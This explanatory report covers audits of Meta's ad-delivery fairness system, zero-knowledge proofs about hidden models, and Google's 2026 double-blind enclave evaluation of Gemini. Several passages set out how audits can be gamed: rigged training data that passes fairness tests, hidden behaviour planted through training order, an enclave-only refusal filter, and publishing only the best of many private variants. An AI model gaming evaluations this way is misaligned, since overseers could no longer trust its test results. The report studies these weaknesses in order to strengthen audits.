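|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The figures had improved since early 2023, when Guidehouse certified only 77.2 percent of the larger ads as within 10 percent for race.

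Guidehouse worked from a summary of each ad, which gave the impressions for each group and Meta's calculation of the variance. It recalculated the variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but Guidehouse couldn't check whether Meta had counted the impressions correctly, because it had no records of individual users or impressions and ran no ads of its own. A zero-knowledge proof could have verified the same arithmetic without giving Guidehouse the summaries, but it would also have left the impression counts unchecked.

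To test Meta's method for distortions, Guidehouse built an artificial data set with 10 million combinations of surname and postal area. It found that the results were sensitive to the 50 percent threshold for estimating race. The noise could also make ads with few impressions look fairer than they were, because Meta doesn't let a noisy count fall below zero. Guidehouse considered both the threshold and the floor at zero reasonable. It then recalculated coverage as if every ad with certain gaps in its data had failed. One of the race figures fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target.

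The Justice Department published Guidehouse's reports, so outsiders could read the formula, the targets and the results, but not the data for individual ads. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta welcomed the first report as another step toward "fairness and equity in our ads system".

### Three weaknesses in the targets

In *External Evaluation*, Imana and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Southern California first asked what Meta could do while still meeting the targets.

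 They found three ways to comply without giving more people a chance to see an ad.

The first is to count impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the impressions split evenly and the variance can be zero.

Meta could also leave out its biggest advertisers. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much toward coverage as one with a million, and the targets allow 19 percent of the larger ads to exceed the 10 percent limit for race. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, as a stand-in. A random 19 percent of the ads had about 19 percent of the impressions, but the largest 19 percent had 78.9 percent. They did not show that Meta chooses ads in this way. The certified figures are slight evidence against it, because ads with more than 1,000 impressions did better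 than the wider group, but that category includes both modest and enormous ads.

Finally, Meta could reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the favored group without showing it to anyone new, which researchers call leveling down.

### Testing the system with $20 ads

The team then tested VRS using only the tools Meta offers to any advertiser. Meta applies VRS when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, so the researchers ran each ad twice, once with the label and once without. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers used other ads whose delivery they expected to skew, such as one for a hair product associated with Black women and one for golf. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

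Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads. The researchers got around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which list race. They uploaded lists that contained only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from others. When Meta reported where people had seen an ad, the researchers could tell their race from the location.

The team ran 36 pairs of ads, half to measure race and half to measure sex. Without VRS, the variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance for sex had less room to improve, since it was already within 5 percent for 15 of the 18 ads without VRS.

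These results depend on an estimate of the eligible audience, which only Meta can measure. The researchers used the average delivery of their own VRS ads as their estimate, 42 percent Black and 58 percent white. This is partly circular, because ads tend to fall close to their own average. But the accounts Meta matched to the voter lists were 43 percent Black and 57 percent white, which supports the estimate.

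Ads with VRS also reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 percent more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less, which is an example of leveling down. The researchers also tried splitting the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This generally reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. They don't present it as a finished solution, but the result suggests that the losses came from Meta's design rather than from the goal of fairness.

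Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, where the settlement's targets did not apply. The hair-product ad shows how much the targets mattered:

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The team tested only one ad, on three audiences for each label. Still, VRS worked much better where Meta was legally required to meet a numerical target.

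### What the outsiders could not test

The certified coverage figures describe all the housing ads on Meta's platforms, so the researchers could not check them. They compared only Black and white users, in one state, and never tested a real housing ad. They showed the two copies of each ad to different people so that the copies would not compete with each other, but this means competition from other advertisers may also have differed between the copies. Guidehouse had data on every relevant housing ad but could not confirm its accuracy. The researchers gathered their own evidence, but on only a few dozen ads.

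The privacy noise makes it harder to combine outsiders' measurements with Meta's figures, because Meta can attribute differences between them to the noise. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not disclose the strength of the noise, even to the reviewer. According to Guidehouse's report, however, the January 2023 agreement on targets included the noise settings, so the reviewer may have known them.

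Meta says it adds the noise to prevent anyone from identifying an individual's estimated race and to avoid creating lasting records of its users' race. This concern is serious, since a leaked list of millions of people by race could do great harm. Imana and colleagues reply that the estimation method is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and zip code can make the same estimate. They also note that the data went only to a reviewer, presumably under strict legal terms. They recommend that future settlements require a certificate that the company has applied the noise correctly.

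Privacy cannot explain everything that Meta withheld. Guidehouse received no information about costs, and advertisers could not see how VRS had changed their bids. Meta could have published the average effect of VRS on cost and reach without revealing anyone's race.

### The end of the settlement

Meta had to meet the targets only during the settlement, which was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, listed no order ending it early or extending it, so the settlement has presumably expired.

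Meta had to report every four months until then, but the Justice Department's case page lists only five reviews, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The page dates from January 2025, as does the one by the department's prosecutors, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*. The public therefore can't find certified results for the last year and a half of the settlement on either page.

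### The Ad Observatory accounts

The researchers who tested VRS could create the evidence they needed by buying ads. A team at New York University had instead relied on Facebook users who volunteered to install a browser plug-in. The plug-in recorded how the platform targeted political ads at them, and the team's Ad Observatory collected the results.

On August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, including those of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. To justify this, Facebook cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, according to NYU Tandon's *FTC rejects Facebook’s justification for cutting off researchers as ‘inaccurate’*. The FTC had strengthened that order after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which ended in a $5 billion settlement. Facebook also said that the plug-in evaded its detection systems and collected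 user data in bulk, according to a news story by Marcy Gordon.

Two days later the FTC rejected the legal argument. Levine (2021), acting head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*. He called the suggestion that the order had required the shutdown "inaccurate" and said that shielding targeted advertising from scrutiny ran counter to the FTC's work on privacy. According to The Hill's *FTC hits Facebook over ‘inaccurate’ explanation for banning researchers*, the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook had broken a promise to contact the agency in advance.

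By then Facebook had changed its explanation. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the company told *Wired* that the researchers had violated privacy terms it had created in response to the order.

The agency that enforced the order said it did not require the ban, which is good evidence that Facebook used privacy law as an excuse. It is weaker evidence that the company had no real concern about privacy, because Levine's letter included no review of the plug-in's code. Volunteers can consent to share their own data but not that of friends who appear on their screens, so a careless plug-in could have exposed people who had not agreed to take part. Facebook could have addressed that risk by requesting an independent review of what the plug-in collected. Disabling the accounts also protected Facebook from research into its advertising.

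### Audits as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of audits that reassure more than they examine. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he argued that auditors often check an organization's systems of control instead of its actual work, and that organizations remake themselves so that auditors can check them. Such auditing can fail because an organization may keep the audit apart from its real work, so nothing changes, or because the audit's measures may crowd out the purpose they were meant to serve.

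Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu raised a similar concern about AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). Audit-washing, like greenwashing, gives false assurance. A company can cite an audit with weak methods or unclear standards while continuing a harmful practice.

Guidehouse's work fits Power's description of auditors who check the controls. The firm tested Meta's method on artificial data and repeated its calculations, and Meta both chose and paid the firm. But unlike the audits Power describes, the settlement had an effect. VRS changed who saw the test ads, and people with no ties to Meta measured the change, so the housing certificates were not compliance theater.

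This case is closer to the other kind of failure Power describes. The purpose was to give people a fair chance of seeing housing ads, but compliance was measured by the balance of impressions. Meta met that measure with a system that showed ads to fewer people in the outside tests.

The charge of audit-washing is harder to settle. The standards were precise and public, the opposite of those Goodman and Trehu criticize. But a reader of Meta's statement about "fairness and equity" could assume that the certificate covered more than it did, including employment and credit ads. A certificate that named the product, the two characteristics and the unit of measurement would have made that mistake less likely.

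Outsiders could criticize the measure because the Justice Department had published it, but they had no part in choosing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* objects on similar grounds to the work of Kroll and colleagues, whose proofs would show that an agency had followed its own rules. It argues that this kind of accountability reassures people about the rules but gives them no say in what the rules are. The government and Meta negotiated the VRS targets, and the outside evaluation appeared in June 2025, with only a year of the settlement left.

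*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide from the civil-rights group Upturn, proposes requiring companies to count the people an ad reaches, supply the data needed for an external evaluation, and set goals that advertisers and independent auditors can measure for themselves. Without such requirements, outside testing depends on access that the company can withdraw. The VRS researchers needed Meta to accept their ads and report where people saw them, much as the Ad Observatory team had needed Facebook accounts.

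## Zero-knowledge audits of hidden AI models

Guidehouse had to trust Meta's impression counts, and the outside researchers could test only a few dozen ads. With zero-knowledge proofs, a developer could answer questions about all of its data without revealing it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that does this for small models, starting with questions about how the developer trained them.

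They considered three other kinds of audit. A developer could publish everything and let outsiders repeat the training, but that ends the secrecy. It could open its files to a third party, if both sides can find one they trust. Or several parties could carry out the training jointly on data that none of them can see. They estimated that joint training of a small image model might require sending 5 petabytes of data, at a cost of $450,000.

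### From training data to an answer

ZKAudit works as follows:

1. The developer commits to every item in its training data and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the items. A developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behavior in the model.
3. Training changes the model's weights in many small steps. For each step, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old ones and the committed data.
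4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An auditor asks a question in the form of a program, F. The developer runs F on the committed data and weights, then publishes the answer and a proof that it ran F correctly.

The proofs can handle only whole numbers, so the developer has to turn every calculation into equations between them. To prove that b is a ÷ c, rounded to the nearest whole number, it supplies a remainder r such that

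2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

7 ÷ 4 rounds to b = 2, and r = 2 fits because 14 + 4 = 16 + 2. A developer who claimed b = 1 would need r = 10, which is over the limit of 8. Earlier systems always rounded down, and the errors added up. In one image model, rounding to the nearest number instead raised accuracy from 59.1 to 70.4 percent.

### Four audits and their prices

The team tested ZKAudit on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to 3.5 million weights, and on a film recommender with about a million. Proving one training step on one image took 26 to 328 seconds, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of three image collections. The team trained the models in full but only estimated the cost of the training proofs. The estimates started at $282 for a model within 1 percent of normal accuracy.

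| Question | What the audit used | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recommender rank a film lower than it should? (within 5 points) | 600 samples | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 point | 14,979 samples | $10.59 |
| Do any training images resemble a copyright holder's work? | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs or settings had been different? | Two training runs on film ratings | $8,456 |

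An audit of the demographics in the training images would also cost $108. The sample sizes in the first two rows come from a standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the error the auditor will tolerate, and δ is the chance of a larger error in a given direction. With δ = 0.05, an ε of 0.05 requires 600 samples and an ε of 0.01 requires 14,979. The actual errors were smaller, at 1.1 and 0.1 percentage points.

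These models were small, and the team presents the audits as proofs of concept. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), and it cannot detect whether somebody manipulated the training data before the developer committed to it. The developer can also refuse to answer a question, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the example of a program F that prints out the training data.

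### Proving a large model's answers

By late 2026, developers could prove the output of far larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) compares FlashProve with his own rival system. The table adds zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed on a smaller model. A token is a word or part of a word.

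| System | Model's size | Proving time | Are the weights safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's figure is for Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta has released, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Pogorelec (2026) reports a 70- to 95-fold overhead for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

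A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, but it is not zero-knowledge because it reveals a little about the model. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so he recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method that commits to a record of the model's calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a small part of it for checking, but that part includes some of the model's weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) scaled to a 70-billion-weight model, in a single run, by proving only a sample of its layers.

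The proofs for large models also cover less than a user might expect. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes because it is valid for the shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

Both systems replace the original model with a whole-number copy, which does not always produce the same next token. In tests on Wikipedia text, FlashProve's copy produced a different token from the original 6.8 percent of the time on one set of passages and 9.4 percent on another, and Sable's did so 13.7 percent of the time. The proof applies only to the copy, so the provider has to serve that copy to customers, and anyone testing the model's safety has to test the copy too.

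FlashProve appeared two months after *Beyond Training* judged such proofs too demanding for the largest models, and it shows that model size is no longer the obstacle. But proofs still multiply the computing required by at least 70, so a provider is more likely to prove occasional replies for an audit than every reply it sends. Few outsiders have checked such performance figures. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reran one published system on a model with 270 million weights and proved 57.1 tokens a minute, 11 percent below the reported rate.

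### Proving how a model learned

Training is much harder to prove because it takes a long time, keeps changing the weights and often involves randomness, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. The table, which draws mainly on figures collected in *zkLLMPoT*, shows how much developers can prove.

| System | What the developer proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Each training step | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | Up to 328 seconds per image |
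| Kaizen | Each training step | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Each step of later adjustments | Language model | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | A score after training | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, once |

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing language model, here by changing only a small set of added weights. At its reported speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves this kind of fine-tuning, on models with billions of weights. *ZKBoost* (2026) proves training for XGBoost, a decision-tree method suited to tables of data such as loan records.

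zkLLMPoT leaves the training out altogether. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The cost therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took. The 131 seconds is an estimate, which the researchers reached by timing the parts of the calculation separately on artificial data and adding them up.

None of these systems proves the training of a large language model from scratch, which limits what outsiders can learn. A photographer could use ZKAudit to find out whether a small image classifier was trained on pictures like hers, but a novelist cannot get the same proof about a leading chatbot. The chatbot's maker could commit to a list of books and prove that the novelist's book is missing, but not that the chatbot learned only from that list.

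### What a fairness proof establishes

Researchers have also designed proofs for claims that a hidden model is fair, and these use at least two different meanings of the word.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system for publicly checking the fairness of fully connected neural networks while keeping their weights secret. These are a simple type of network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. According to a review by Luck and colleagues, FairProof certifies individual fairness, meaning that the model treats similar people alike. Somebody has to decide who counts as similar. The definition might cover only applicants who are identical except for sex, or it might also allow their incomes to differ by up to $500.

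*OATH* (2024) certifies group fairness, meaning results do not differ too much between groups such as men and women. It works with any model that scores people, as long as the company can prove that each score is correct. The company commits to its model, customers receive their answers as usual, and an auditor later checks a limited number of those answers. That number hardly grows as the company serves more customers. OATH ran 1,343 times faster than earlier work on neural networks and can handle models with tens of millions of weights.

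*FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) took a third approach, deriving mathematical limits on how unfair a model can be. It proved those limits for a hidden model with 47 million weights in 343 seconds.

A model can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in the other. A lender's model could treat all similar applicants alike and still reject most people from one neighborhood because their incomes are lower. FairProof could certify such a model, and OATH would reveal the difference between neighborhoods if the auditor chose to compare them.

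### Proofs as regulatory paperwork

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) proposed a framework, ZKMLOps, for building zero-knowledge proofs into the way models are developed and run, partly to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) built and tested the framework, and found that full zero-knowledge proofs suit on-demand audits, where the verifier wants to rely only on cryptography and be able to repeat the check later. For a constant stream of decisions, it recommended checking a sample, or using enclaves if the verifier is willing to trust the hardware.

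In one of its measurements, a simple statistical model of a kind that banks have long used took 4.7 millionths of a second to make a decision without a proof. Adding a proof that took only one second would make each decision take more than 200,000 times as long. That delay would hardly matter to a lender that makes a few hundred decisions a day, but a company that screens millions of card payments couldn't wait a second for each one.

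### A lender with a two-point gap

A hypothetical lender publishes a commitment to its model and a valid proof of this statement: "On data set D, the approval rates for groups A and B differ by no more than 3 percentage points." The lender chose D, which contains 1,000 people from each group. Here is how the model treats them, and how it treats the next 1,000 real applicants from each group:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history | Approval rate |
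|---|---|---|---|
| Data set D, group A | 648 of 900 approved | 32 of 100 approved | 68% |
| Data set D, group B | 630 of 900 approved | 30 of 100 approved | 66% |
| Real applicants, group A | 648 of 900 approved | 32 of 100 approved | 68% |
| Real applicants, group B | 455 of 650 approved | 105 of 350 approved | 56% |

The same model has an approval gap of 2 points on the lender's data and 12 points among real applicants. It approves 70 percent of people in group B with a long credit history and 30 percent of those with a short one. The gap is wider among real applicants because 35 percent of those in group B have a short history, compared with 10 percent of group B in the lender's data.

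The lender might reply that its data compares similar people. A regulator could accept that or object that short credit histories themselves result from past exclusion. The proof can't settle this disagreement, and anyone who sees only the certificate won't know about it. If the statement also had to give the share of short histories in each group, a reader could at least compare those shares with the shares among the lender's real customers.

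This lender used real people and an unaltered model. A less honest one would have other options.

**Invented data.** The lender could fill D with imaginary members of group B who have excellent finances. A commitment would prevent it from changing these records but would not show that they were false. Publishing the data may not reveal the deception either. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier research in which a company could fool auditors by releasing a biased sample of its decisions as evidence of fairness.

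If the lender knows the test in advance, it can manipulate its training data so that its model passes. Luck and colleagues produced models that passed an audit with more than 99 percent accuracy but scored below 30 percent on new examples of the same kind. They did the same for fairness and privacy audits, and ordinary statistical tests did not detect the altered data. They found six of nine published proof systems at least partly vulnerable, although three of those only because they appear to rely on public test data.

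A proof of training would not catch this. The lender trains the model honestly on data that it has rigged, so every step passes.

After the test, the lender could use a different model for customers, or use the certified one but let loan officers overrule it whenever they like.

Approval rates miss some harms. They don't measure the price of a loan, so if the lender approved both groups equally often but charged group B three percentage points more interest, the gap in approval rates would be zero. They also leave out people whom a branch discouraged from applying.

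### Defenses and the order of events

Luck and colleagues recommend new test data, which must be independent of the model and its training data. The developer must therefore commit to its model before the auditor supplies the data, as in zkLLMPoT, and each audit needs a new set.

In the lender's case, a random sample of 1,000 real applicants from each group would show a gap of about 12 points, give or take 4, and the proof would fail. But if the auditor draws that sample from a list the lender supplies, the lender can leave some applicants out, and a proof about the rest would still be valid.

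Proofs attached to live answers help with this. Each applicant would receive a decision and a proof that the certified model made it from the details on her form. Without a valid proof, she would know something was wrong and could complain. Generating these proofs should be practical for a small credit model. OATH goes further, because its auditor measures fairness on the answers customers received rather than on a test set the company assembled. In the review by Luck and colleagues, OATH and FairProof both withstood the rigged-data attack, and both require checks to continue while the model is in use.

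These defenses all concern the model and the data, and none would reveal that group B pays more interest unless somebody thought to ask about it.

### Who can check, and who can ask

The systems differ in whom they can convince:

| System | Who can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Anyone | The training data and the weights |
| FairProof | Anyone | The weights |
| OATH | Customers and an auditor | The weights and the company's data |
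| zkLLMPoT | The auditor, and later users who receive the proof | The weights and the training data |
| Confidential-DPproof | One auditor, who must stay online throughout | The training data and the weights |

Confidential-DPproof, which zkLLMPoT includes in its comparison, certifies that training added enough random noise to protect the people in the data. It took about 100 hours for a simple model with 41,000 weights. The auditor ends up with no proof to pass on to a journalist.

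A rejected applicant who checks her own proof learns that the certified model produced the decision. She can't tell from one decision whether the model is fair to people like her, because that takes thousands of decisions and a record of who belongs to which group. A regulator can collect both and can order the lender to answer a question about interest rates. The public can check a ZKAudit proof but can't force the developer to answer a particular question, so the developer can answer only those that make it look good. A regulator that chose the question and the data could learn more from a private proof than the public learns from an open one. The regulator could also require a publicly verifiable proof and publish it with the question, so that others could judge whether it had asked the right one.

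### Borrowers' records and the lender's model

Most of these systems hide the weights, which belong to the developer. Some also hide personal data, but only from the people who check the proof. The developer still has the data, and its model may repeat some of it to customers. Of these systems, only Confidential-DPproof certifies something that directly protects the people whose data was used to train the model.

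Zero-knowledge proofs also don't hide the result they prove. zkLLMPoT can prove how well a model predicts a particular piece of text, and an unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. An author might want that result to be public. But if the text is a patient's medical record, a public proof could reveal that she was treated at a certain hospital, which is a good reason to show the proof only to her or to a regulator.

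The lender has no such reason to hide its approval gap, which is a total over thousands of people.

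## The double-blind evaluation of Google's Gemini model

Auditors need test questions that the developer has never seen. But a developer that runs the test on its own computers sees every question, so the auditor can safely use each question only once. On August 27, 2026, Google announced that two outside organizations had tested one of its Gemini models inside a secure enclave, which hid their questions from Google and the model from them. Google calls this a double-blind evaluation.

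The evaluators got a test that Google could not easily train its model to pass. The public learned how the partners ran the test, but not how safe the model's answers were.

### Why evaluators hide their questions

Outsiders usually test a company's model by sending questions to the company's servers, where the company can read them. The company could then train a later model on those questions, deliberately or by accident. Contracts and promises not to store the questions reduce this risk, but the evaluator has to trust the company to honor them. Trask and colleagues, who reported on the Gemini test, cite a study of 31 models and say roughly half showed strong evidence of leaked test material.

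The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model. Companies give some evaluators access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but the team knows of no company that has handed over a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret. The weights are worth a lot of money, and some models could be dangerous if malicious people obtained them.

Even when the questions are secret, a developer that controls which results of a double-blind test are released could test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues also mention a company that did this on a public leaderboard with 27 private versions of a model. The company was Meta, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

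### Structured transparency

The thinking behind the pilot goes back to *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* by Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), a paper about sharing sensitive information for one purpose without allowing its use for others. They define structured transparency as enforcing rules, set in advance, about who should know what and when, and what they should be able to do with it. In one of their examples, a bomb-sniffing dog can show a guard that a bag is safe without showing him what is in it.

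They trace many of the difficulties to what they call the copy problem, which is that anyone who receives information can usually do what they like with it afterwards. This makes evaluators worry about sharing their questions and developers worry about sharing their weights.

The framework has five parts, which apply to a model test as follows:

| Part | What it guarantees | In a test of a hidden model |
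|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The evaluator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the inputs | A score does not give away the questions |
| Input verification | The inputs come from the right source | The weights belong to the model that the developer named |
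| Output verification | The processing went as agreed | An attestation gives the fingerprint of the software |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | Both sides must approve the code |

The 2020 paper covers how to enforce such rules, but not who ought to learn what, because different communities will disagree about that. That choice still matters a great deal. In a secret ballot, another of the paper's examples, everybody learns the totals without learning how a neighbor voted. A model test could likewise keep the weights and questions secret and make the score public. The framework would apply just as well to a test whose score only the developer receives. The paper warns that some privacy technologies could reduce accountability.

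### A trial with nothing at stake

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software that lets organizations run a calculation together on data they don't share. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that none of the material was secret. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a biology data set called CAMEL-bio replaced the institute's confidential tests.

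Each organization put its material on its own server, along with a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test program using the mocks. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the program. The enclave received the real material, ran the program and returned the results to the researcher.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Participants spent nearly all the remaining time preparing and approving a test of five rows of public data. They found the security details hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

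The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The trial showed that the steps worked in sequence, but it used two public assets, so it couldn't show whether a company would trust an enclave with a model it wanted to protect.

### The parties and the model in 2026

In the second pilot, Google supplied such a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which it had released in stable form in July 2025 and described as the fastest and cheapest in its 2.5 family. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), calls the model "frontier class", but by then it was over a year old, and it could run on a single chip.

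The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran the first test. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies. The test drew its questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, using a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

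Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined provided PySyft for both tests. The tests ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one Nvidia H100 chip running in a similar protected mode.

### From mock model to graded answers

Trask and colleagues set out the general procedure in seven steps:

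1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its questions and grading code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off, but it gets no other special power.
3. Each party requests an attestation and compares the software's fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If they need to fit their code together, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the test. They can skip this step if the model accepts questions in a standard format.
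5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, and may black out secret passages of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code once both have approved it and releases the result. The parties choose who receives the result when they submit the code.

In the first test, AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the answers, which its own staff then graded. Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

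The blacked-out code in steps 5 and 6 is the hardest part. In a double-blind test, two users share the enclave and need protection from each other as well as from the company that owns the computer. Each may have to approve a program it cannot fully read, because the code that runs a commercial model may contain trade secrets and an evaluator may want to hide how it grades. The problem would be simple if both could read all the code. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could agree on a short program, check its fingerprint, send in their bank balances and receive only the answer.

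Trask and colleagues address this by checking the individual operations in the code. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, which come from public software libraries. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For instance, Google could hide 200 lines of code, and AVERI would learn only that they add, multiply and compare. Those lines could do any calculation with AVERI's questions but could not send them to Google.

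The list of permitted operations restricts where the questions can go, but not how the model answers them. In principle, a developer could use those operations to build a filter that recognizes questions about nerve gas and refuses them, even if its customers use a version without the filter. The published procedure also has no step that compares the weights in the enclave with those that customers use. An evaluator could look for differences by sending some ordinary questions to both the enclave and the public service, but could not send the secret questions to the public service without revealing them.

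### Google's place in the chain of trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of this design in three ways.

Google's code for running Gemini includes proprietary components that are not in public libraries, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew and accepted this, so it had to rely partly on Google's good faith not to leak the questions through the unchecked code.

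Outsiders also couldn't fully confirm which operating system the enclave was running. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so no outsider can rebuild the system and get the same fingerprint.

The third problem is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, which helped certify that Google could not read the questions. Google had a possible motive to read them, because the pilot tested its own model on its own cloud.

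The 2024 trial was more independent in this respect:

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, with public weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Unused AILuminate questions, and Singapore's private set |
| Code that both sides could read | All of it | Only part of it |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |

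Google could have used another company's cloud, but it would then have had to send its weights to a competitor's data center and trust the enclave there. Enclaves are supposed to make that risk acceptable, but Google avoided it by keeping the model on its own cloud, which left more of the risk with the evaluators.

The announcement mentions none of these limits. Its statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the technical evidence supports. A more accurate statement would be that Google could see them only by misusing its own services or hiding something in the unchecked code.

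Google had little reason to do either in the pilot. Cheating would have gained it a few questions, and it would have lost a great deal of trust if anyone had found out. The temptation would be greater if a test could block the release of a major product. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to matter most for highly sensitive evaluations, such as those that cover cybersecurity or are run by government bodies. An intelligence agency with classified questions would probably want the three gaps closed first.

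### No published score

Google's announcement refers readers to the technical report for the "methodology and findings", but the report contains no results for Gemini. MINT Research, which also read AVERI's account of the pilot, found that no score was public. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

The technology let the parties choose who would receive the result, so they could have included the public. Knowing that the model had answered 83 of 100 questions safely would not let anyone reconstruct the questions or the weights.

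There may have been other reasons for not publishing the results. The partners wanted to demonstrate a method, and a score from a small sample could have misled people about the model. Google may also have agreed to take part only if the results stayed private, though the published accounts do not say so.

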